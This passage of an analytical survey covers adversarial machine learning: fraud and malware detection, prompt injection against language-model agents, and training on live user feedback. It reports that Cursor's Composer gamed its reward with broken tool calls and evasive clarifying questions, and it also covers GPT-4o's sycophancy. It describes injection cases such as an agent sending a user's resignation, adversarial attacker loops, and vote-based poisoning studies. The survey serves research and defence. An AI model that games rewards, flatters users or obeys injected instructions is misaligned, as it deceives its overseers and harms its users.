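Retraining restored most of the accuracy each time, but the next attacker lowered it again. Rivas and Piplai report an average accuracy of 35 per cent after attacks, compared with about 68 per cent in the earlier work. The two figures may not be comparable. The attackers don't alter harmless packets, so an accuracy of 4 per cent is hard to explain unless the test consists almost entirely of altered malicious ones. On the combined data, which include harmless traffic, accuracy after the four attacks averages 61 per cent.

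The results also don't establish that diversity caused the damage. In another test, a single attacker had three turns in a row before the next one took over, and accuracy after its three attacks was 89, 32 and 5 per cent, almost the same as with three different attackers. An attacker that keeps learning may therefore be as dangerous as a varied team. These attackers also add small numbers to a packet's features instead of editing particular header fields, and the altered features may not correspond to a packet that would work on a real network.

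### Criminals who respond after a delay

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models money laundering across several banks. Each bank sees only some of a criminal's transfers, so the banks could detect more laundering by pooling what their models have learned. The criminals notice which accounts the authorities freeze and, after a delay of $\delta$ periods, respond by splitting transfers, changing their timing or route, or switching to new accounts.

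The proposed scheme rewards banks for accurate warnings. Once investigators establish whether a transfer was criminal, each bank receives credit in proportion to $1-(\hat y-y)^2$, where $\hat y$ is the probability it reported and $y$ is 1 for a crime and 0 otherwise. The credit might be a reduction in regulatory penalties. Honest reports earn the most on average. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while reporting 0.56 earns 0.77.

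Ni and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under certain conditions, though the result is exact only in the limit of many banks. One condition is that a bank's own reports don't affect which cases investigators resolve. This is hard to reconcile with their description of investigations in practice, which begin when a bank flags suspicious activity.

They also prove a bound on the regulator's external regret over $T$ periods. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of ways in which the criminals can adapt and $\gamma$ is the scheme's discount factor, the regret is at most of order

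$$\sqrt{T|\mathcal{A}|\log|\mathcal{A}|}+\delta T(1-\gamma)^2.$$

The second term is the regret due to adaptation, and it grows in proportion to $T$. With a delay of three periods, it is 0.03 per period if $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.75 if $\gamma=0.5$, ignoring constants. Ni and colleagues contrast their bound with the linear regret of a fixed threshold for freezing accounts, but their bound is also linear for any fixed $\gamma$ below 1.

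Ni and colleagues use external regret because low policy regret is generally impossible against adaptive opponents. They argue that the criminals' delay in reacting limits their effective memory, but an opponent who reacts late can still have a long memory. The opponent in Arora and colleagues' proof punishes the learner's first action forever, and it could start a week late and do almost as much damage.

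The remaining evidence comes from simulations on a public benchmark of ten days of synthetic transactions. Detection is scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. When the criminals adapted, the score on the first test day fell from 0.474 to 0.413 with a fixed threshold, but only to 0.468 with the new scheme and $\gamma=0.9$.

Ni and colleagues warn that requiring banks to share information can backfire. Customers dislike delays and wrongly frozen accounts, so a bank that flags many transfers may lose business to less careful rivals, while all the banks share the benefit of catching criminals. Each bank therefore has a reason to understate its suspicions. If banks severely understate them, the shared model detects less than each bank's own model would, and the banks still bear the costs of sharing.

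The proof shows that sharing without incentives produces lower total welfare than no sharing if competition is intense enough. It relies mainly on the assumptions that intense competition makes reports uninformative and that distorted reports make detection worse than if the banks worked alone. The proof concerns voluntary sharing, but the argument suits compulsory sharing better, because a bank that lost by taking part could presumably leave a voluntary scheme. In the simulations, every form of sharing does better than none. Banks working alone achieve 53.7 per cent of the best possible welfare, compared with 56.4 per cent for compulsory sharing without incentives, 61.8 per cent for voluntary sharing and 87.3 per cent for the new scheme.

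### Real malware and real fraud

Researchers have collected real malware over long periods. *LAMDA* (2025) contains just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, and covers 1,380 malware families. *McNdroid* (2026) also spans 12 years, and tests on it showed that long-term changes in malware make detectors less reliable and are difficult even for methods designed to adapt to them. These results confirm that the problem exists outside simulations. We can't tell from them how much of the change was a response to detectors, because the datasets don't include malware developers' reasons for changing their apps.

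*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes a working fraud-detection system, with data on over 30 million transactions. The system has about a tenth of a second to decide whether to stop a payment. It then examines completed payments more thoroughly and sends suspicious ones to human investigators. Only 1 per cent of compromised cards are blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30 per cent within a day. Most of the rest take up to a week or ten days.

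Criminals can do a lot in that time. More than 90 per cent of the compromised cards had another transaction within a day of the first fraud, and about two thirds had at least four more. Nguyen and colleagues use these later transactions to help judge the earlier ones. For instance, a payment abroad looks less suspicious if the cardholder then makes several more in the same area. A model that used later transactions detected fraud better than one that used only earlier ones.

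### Late and selective labels

The delays also slow learning. A bank can retrain its model every night, but many of the frauds it learns about began days earlier, and a fraudster who changes methods every week may already be using a different one. Unlike the mail provider in Zrnic and colleagues' example, a bank adapts little faster by retraining often if its labels are a week old. Late labels also weaken change detection. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) points out that drift detectors that rely on recent labels work less well without them.

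A bigger problem is that the detector affects which transactions get labelled. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system in which alerts trigger investigations, which provide the labels. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) adds that a few investigators can check only a small share of alerts, and that some cardholders rarely read their statements. Frauds that nobody notices stay in the data labelled as legitimate payments.

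Suppose criminals commit 1,000 frauds in a month, half by an old method and half by a new one. The detector catches 90 per cent of the old kind and 10 per cent of the new, or 450 and 50 frauds. If only caught frauds are labelled correctly, 90 per cent of the known frauds use the old method, although the new one is just as common. The data also contain 450 frauds of the new kind labelled as legitimate and only 50 labelled as fraud. A model retrained on these data would learn that the new method is usually legitimate.

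*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes outdated performance measurements from biased ones. If neither the delay nor which labels arrive depends on the model or the true label, measured performance is out of date but otherwise unbiased. If the model's decisions affect which labels arrive, the measurement is biased. In lending, labels are missing for applicants the model rejects, since the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. In fraud detection, they tend to be missing for payments the model accepts.

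The card-fraud system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies* combines two classifiers to deal with delayed labels. One learns from recent alerts that investigators have checked, and the other from older transactions whose labels have had time to arrive. This makes the system more current, but its newest labels are biased because they still come only from alerts. Checking a random sample of unflagged payments would reduce this bias but take a lot of work. If one in 1,000 of these payments is fraudulent, investigators have to check about 1,000 to find one fraud.

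Acting on a suspicion can also cut off later evidence. Once a bank freezes an account, it can no longer observe who sends money there. In a simulation by Ni and colleagues, freezing every suspicious account immediately stopped 49 per cent of illicit value from moving. Recording suspicious transfers and waiting longer before freezing accounts stopped 79 per cent.

### Telling hostile change from ordinary drift

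Before the labels arrive, an operator can only monitor the inputs and the model's predictions. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this time the "blind period" and explains why monitoring them is unreliable. Some visible shifts are harmless, while fraudsters adapt in ways that preserve the statistical profile of legitimate transactions. A change detector might therefore flag holiday shopping and miss fraud.

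The causes of change are hard to separate, even in hindsight. *LAMDA* attributes changes in Android apps mainly to malware authors, but also to new programming practices and updates to the operating system's interfaces. All three may alter the same features of an app in the same month.

Dalvi and colleagues' experiments suggest that an adversary can harm a spam filter much more than ordinary drift does. To imitate ordinary drift, they trained filters on the linguistics list and tested them on a different collection of email. These filters did only slightly worse than filters trained on that second collection. But when the simulated spammer could add 20 words, every spam message got past the ordinary filter.

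## Hardening language-model agents against prompt injection

Prompt injection makes a language-model agent act against its user by hiding instructions in what the agent reads. A spam filter also reads text written by its opponents, but it can only deliver or quarantine a message, whereas an agent may be able to send mail, spend money or delete files.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a website and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, so it never runs data as a command. Language models have no such separation. The model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence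 and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the page as untrusted and train the model to ignore any instructions in it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

Prompt injection attacks can be untargeted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published with the model, notes that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Attackers can also buy access to many of these agents and test their attacks on them, much as spammers send test messages to their own accounts.

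Browser agents also weaken the same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since 1995 to stop one website from reading another's data. An agent that can see every site its user is logged in to may carry data across that boundary. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with such agents in early 2026 and found that in four of them, an injection on one page could expose data from another site.

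### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that views pages, clicks and types as its user would. OpenAI launched it in October 2025. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a shared document could manipulate it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published that December, describes a loop for finding such attacks first:

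1. An attacker model writes a candidate injection. OpenAI trained this model by reinforcement learning, so it learns from its successes and failures.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the agent against the best attacker it has, concentrating on attacks that still work. This produces a new checkpoint, and OpenAI had already sent one to all Atlas users.
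5. Engineers study the records for weaknesses outside the model. They may change the monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context or other safeguards.

OpenAI can also imitate attacks that it observes in real use and feed them into the loop.

In one demonstration, the attacker model put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Some attacks took tens or hundreds of steps. Reinforcement learning suits the search for such attacks because their success or failure often isn't clear until the last step.

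The loop lets OpenAI act like a Stackelberg leader. Before committing to a checkpoint, OpenAI uses its own attacker model to estimate how real attackers will respond, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that model predicts their behavior.

OpenAI claims several advantages over outside attackers, including access to the model's internals, knowledge of its own defences and far more computing power. Its own attacker can also read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. But in August 2026, Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described research that had recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers could no longer do this after they told the companies. OpenAI also expects its attacker to improve as language models do, but outside attackers can use better models as well.

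OpenAI did not publish the attacks' success rates before or after the update, so outsiders couldn't judge how much it had helped. It also didn't say how many attacks the loop had found, how long a cycle takes or whether the retrained agent had become worse at ordinary tasks. Six months later, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security company LayerX had got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their guardrails. This shows that Atlas was still vulnerable, but it doesn't show whether Atlas had become harder to attack.

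### Progress in 2026

In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that it used earlier versions of this attacker to train every production model from GPT-5.3 onwards. An early version discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. In a copy of a public competition, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers.

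GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulation of the agent, then used the resulting attack on the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. This supports using simulators to find real weaknesses, but an outsider with a good enough simulation could do the same.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol at an average rate of 3.77 per cent in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the rate for the next model at 0.21 per cent, an eighteenfold reduction. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts fell by a smaller factor, from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. The two results aren't directly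 comparable, because OpenAI's tests count single attempts. But OpenAI also trained Astra against the same kind of attacker it uses in those tests, GPT-Red, so its figure probably overstates how well the model resists unfamiliar attacks.

### How the number of attempts changes the figure

A low success rate per attempt can still mean that a persistent attacker usually succeeds. If each attempt works independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

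$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.005$, the chance is 0.5 per cent for one attempt, 5 per cent for 10 and 63 per cent for 200.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack AI agents. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers would lack, but they couldn't continue an attack after the agent's first response.

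Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed 78.6 per cent by the eighth. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

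The table shows Gray Swan benchmark results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026. Each figure is the estimated chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

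The companies used almost the same set of about 1,800 attacks but different safeguards, so small differences between their models mean little. A single-attempt figure from one company can't be compared with a 15-attempt figure from another.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Gray Swan's benchmark allows repeated attempts, but it uses a fixed collection of attacks that people wrote during competitions against other models, so the attacks don't adapt to the model being tested. Anthropic leaves out models that were targeted in those competitions, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better against it. A low score therefore shows that a model resists attacks designed for other models.

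Such scores can also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. By September, the figure was 4.8 per cent. Anthropic had by then added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its report, but it had also changed how it ran the models, which may explain part of the increase.

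Defences that looked strong against fixed test sets have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested published defences against such attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Dziemian and colleagues cite as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily bypass defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

Anthropic gives a detailed example using Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade improves through search, reinforcement learning and human advice, and it gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version by training it longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The "probes" in the last column are detectors that check incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

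| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but less safe against the stronger one. Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target, and repeated failures may get them detected.

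In the stronger test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through a request answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A classifier passes requests to Opus 4.8 when they appear to involve cyberattacks, which happened about 64 per cent of the time. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though these may have been the milder ones. The safeguard against cyberattacks thus made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection.

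Anthropic's browser test used attacks developed against an earlier model, Opus 4.7. The attacks succeeded in 2.6 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, and in none with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. This is good evidence that auto mode stops these attacks, but the attackers had no chance to work around it.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to evaluate auto mode in the coding agent Claude Code, and none of 720 attack attempts succeeded, according to Willison. If the attempts were independent, this would suggest a success rate below about 0.4 per cent, but only for attacks like those in the test. Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80 per cent of the time. It used manipulated files instead of explicit instructions, so it may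 not count as prompt injection in the strict sense. Spammers similarly switched from text to images.

### Raising the cost or limiting the damage

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and says that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but argues that each turn of the loop makes attacks harder and more expensive. David C agrees that a complete solution is unlikely, but concludes that designers should assume attackers will sometimes deceive the agent, and should limit what it can do when that happens.

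The two approaches affect different parts of the attacker's calculation. Suppose an attacker spends $C$ to develop and send an injection that reaches $N$ agents. If each agent complies with probability $p$ and each success is worth $v$, the attack pays when

$$Npv>C.$$

Training against attacks lowers $p$ and raises $C$, while restricting the agent lowers $v$. If $p$ fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, the attacker would need to reach 18 times as many agents for the same return. The drop may not hinder someone who sends email in bulk much, but it matters more to an attacker who has a single target and must avoid being noticed.

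David C recommends limits enforced by ordinary software, because an attacker's prompt can't override them. One proposal is to reduce an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the content it is reading. An agent reading a stranger's email would then be unable to send messages, so it could not have sent the resignation in OpenAI's demonstration. But it also couldn't send a legitimate reply unless the user stepped in. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can always reword an instruction, and recommends monitoring failed actions, which may reveal an attacker refining an attack. If the remaining risk is too great, the task may not suit a language model.

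Fixed rules can have gaps too. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only certain addresses, so that an injected instruction couldn't make it send private data to an attacker's site. Willison describes how a researcher found that one permitted type of link was enough to leak a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following those links. The new rule works the same way however the attacker words the request, unlike a model trained to refuse such instructions.

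OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, give it narrow instructions and check its requests for confirmation carefully. Checking these requests may provide little protection. In a study of 1,053 paid developers that Willison describes, only 13.6 per cent refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared partway through a session. Auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands.

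The disagreement is mainly about how much access agents should have now. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed, argues that automated attack-finding can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". He wants much clearer boundaries on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. The 2026 results suggest that training has achieved more than this implies, since attack success rates on several tests have fallen sharply. The results are weaker evidence that agents can be trusted with actions their users can't undo. After about 6,000 attempts to extract secrets from one email assistant had failed, Willison (2026) still advised against using such systems where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

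For coding agents, Willison and Rehberger recommend a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys. An email assistant is harder to isolate because it needs to read private messages and reply to them.

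## Learning from the feedback of live users

Some developers train their deployed models on how users react to them. Real users are more varied than any simulation, but anyone who uses the product can influence what the model learns. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains two of its systems this way.

### Suggestions that users accept or reject

Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion system mentioned earlier, predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day because it runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept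 a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

The model therefore earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and any further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient* method. The model's choices are partly random, and training makes choices that earned high rewards more likely and those that earned low rewards less likely. If $J$ is the average reward and $\theta$ the model's weights, the direction of improvement is

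$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big].$$

The average is over actions the current policy chooses. Once training changes the weights, the existing data come from an older policy, so Cursor deploys a new checkpoint and collects fresh reactions about every two hours.

This training led to 21 per cent fewer suggestions and a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of every 79. The number of accepted suggestions would hardly change, while rejected ones would fall from 70 to 49, so most of the gain comes from interrupting programmers less.

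### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor also trains Composer on live use:

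1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
4. It tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

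The whole cycle takes about five hours. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, much sooner than a bank learns about most frauds. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a complete result.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. With live training, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margins of error. The first two measures probably resemble the reactions that Cursor rewards, so they are weaker evidence that the model improved in other ways.

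### How Composer avoided bad scores

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer's live training.

The first involved *tool calls*, the formatted requests with which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer therefore never received a negative reward for broken calls, and it learned to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20 per cent chance of success. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call has no effect on training, as if it had earned 0. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely and broken calls more common. Jackson and colleagues call the broken calls deliberate, but Composer could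 have learned to make them after producing a few by chance. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

In the second case, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask instead of editing never reversed. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor's staff hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

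Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing. That suits Tab, because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion, but someone who gives Composer a task expects it to do the work.

Avoiding hard edits can improve the figures used to judge a model. Suppose Composer receives 60 easy requests and 40 risky ones, and users keep 95 per cent of the easy edits and half of the risky ones. If it attempts them all, users keep 77 of 100 edits. If it asks a question instead of making each risky edit, they keep 57 of 60, or 95 per cent, but end up with 20 fewer useful edits. A rise in the share of edits that users keep is therefore a sign of improvement only if Composer edits as often as before, and the published A/B results don't include how often it edits.

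In both hacks, the policy exploited a flaw in Cursor's reward, and users hadn't changed their behaviour. Ride-hailing drivers who log off together to raise prices are instead exploiting the policy. Cursor could correct its reward and continue training, but an organisation whose users send misleading signals has to decide which signals to trust, and those users can adapt to its decision. Cursor retrains faster than most users change their habits, which could give organised users the leader's position.

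### Whether real users stop reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder for a model to get away with, because real users want their work done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

That condition rules out reward hacking by assumption, because reward hacking occurs only when the reward fails to capture what users want. The two hacks also don't support the claim well. Users may have disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their reactions had no effect on training. Cursor's monitoring exposed the hack involving clarifying questions, which users' reactions had not been enough to stop.

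Live training does prevent one kind of cheating. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, explains that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and will then try tricks to get a better reward. But developers can also catch reward hacking in simulations. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal. Cursor monitors for such behaviour and adds rewards to correct it when needed.

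Users can correct a model only if they notice the fault and the reward reflects their reaction. Programmers will notice an unfinished task but may miss a security flaw in working code. In conversation, users may even prefer the worse answer.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version of the model was *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

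OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combined several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A small change in the weight given to users' votes can reverse which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' votes, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1. If votes make up 40 per cent of the reward, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.76, but at 50 per cent the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75.

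User feedback didn't reveal the problem before the release. Users in an A/B test seemed to like the model, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. It completed the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

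OpenAI says the model learned from votes during training, before the release, so the incident doesn't show a model picking up bad behaviour from its users over a few days. OpenAI thinks the votes probably amplified the sycophancy, but how much they contributed is unclear, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Nobody had to attack the system for this to happen, since people voted for answers they liked, and those votes were a poor guide to which answers were good for them.

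The case is strong evidence that user approval does not reliably reveal reward hacking in a chatbot. Programmers are better able to catch it, because they can at least check whether the code runs.

### What Tay learned

Microsoft's chatbot Tay faced openly hostile users. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and suspended it within 16 hours, after it posted racist and sexist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan joined in, and that many of the worst messages came from a "repeat after me" game, in which Tay posted whatever a user dictated.

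Before Microsoft released its chatbot Tay, one of the company's researchers told BuzzFeed News, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets." A chatbot can repeat a sentence without learning anything, though. In 2015, Gawker Media got a Coca-Cola bot, designed to retweet fans' messages, to post excerpts from *Mein Kampf* (Fortune, 2016).

But users didn't dictate all of Tay's offensive messages. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Tay may have learned such answers from users, as BuzzFeed News assumes, but outsiders don't know how it processed its conversations. Hostile users may have changed its weights, added phrases to a stored collection, or found questions that brought out material it already had. OpenAI, by contrast, confirmed that it had trained GPT-4o on users' votes, but those users weren't trying to corrupt the model.

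### Learning from what users say next

A user's next message carries much more information than a vote, because it may explain what was wrong with an answer. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models on these messages by *self-distillation*. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. Here the two are the same model, but the teacher is also given the user's next message.

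The method goes through the answer token by token. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th token based on the conversation so far, and $q_i$ the probability it gives to the same token when it can also see the user's next message. The token's score is

$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. For example, suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model answers with a whole sentence, and the user complains. Given the complaint, the model would still begin with "yes" but would be unlikely to continue. If the probability of the token after "yes" falls from 0.5 to 0.05, its $A_i$ is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3. The model learns to stop after "yes" without anyone assigning a reward.

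Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 14,000 real conversations selected because they contained feedback. The model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its win rate on a general chat benchmark rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. When they used randomly selected conversations instead, the gains were about half as large, and the score on difficult maths and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

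The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who preferred concise, casual answers, a smaller model beat its original version over 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model quickly adapted.

A manipulative user could exploit this speed. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not "by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". Irrelevant replies have little effect on training, because a sudden question about arithmetic, for example, hardly changes how the model would have written the previous email. But an attacker can write relevant replies. Under the idealised assumptions of their theory, training increases the reward of whoever is talking to the model, so a model talking to an attacker learns to serve the attacker's goal. Kleine Buening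 and colleagues suggest that developers could add principles to the teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets feedback.

Cursor used a similar method to train Composer 2.5. For instance, when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the teacher sees a hint listing the available tools. If developers write the hints, outsiders have much less control over what the model learns.

### Poisoning through votes

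Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied whether one ordinary user could change a model for everyone using only prompts and votes. The attacker, who can't edit the training data or write the model's answers, phrases requests so that the model sometimes gives false or harmful answers, then votes for them. When the developer next trains on user feedback, the model may learn to give such answers to other people.

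The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 training examples, of which 10 per cent were poisoned and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's preferred answer.

| Attacker's aim | Choosing between two answers, without poisoning | Choosing between two answers, with poisoning | Answering freely, with poisoning |
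|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only that score would not notice the attack.

The results for free answers are the most relevant to everyday use. False facts rarely appeared in them. Even when Hillel and colleagues poisoned half of 10,000 examples, the model gave false answers only 16 per cent of the time. Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often.

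The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. Honest feedback may do little to weaken an attack, because most of it concerns other subjects and doesn't contradict the false claim. But large companies may train on far more feedback, and the experiments don't show whether 100 poisoned examples would still matter among millions.

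The training method also made a large difference. The results in the table are for KTO, which learns from separate positive and negative votes. With DPO, which learns from preferences between pairs of answers, the model chose the false claim about the animal only 11 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but 11 per cent is much lower than 51 to 65 per cent. They couldn't test the safeguards of commercial systems, which might limit how much feedback from one account enters training.

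### Poison at successive stages of training

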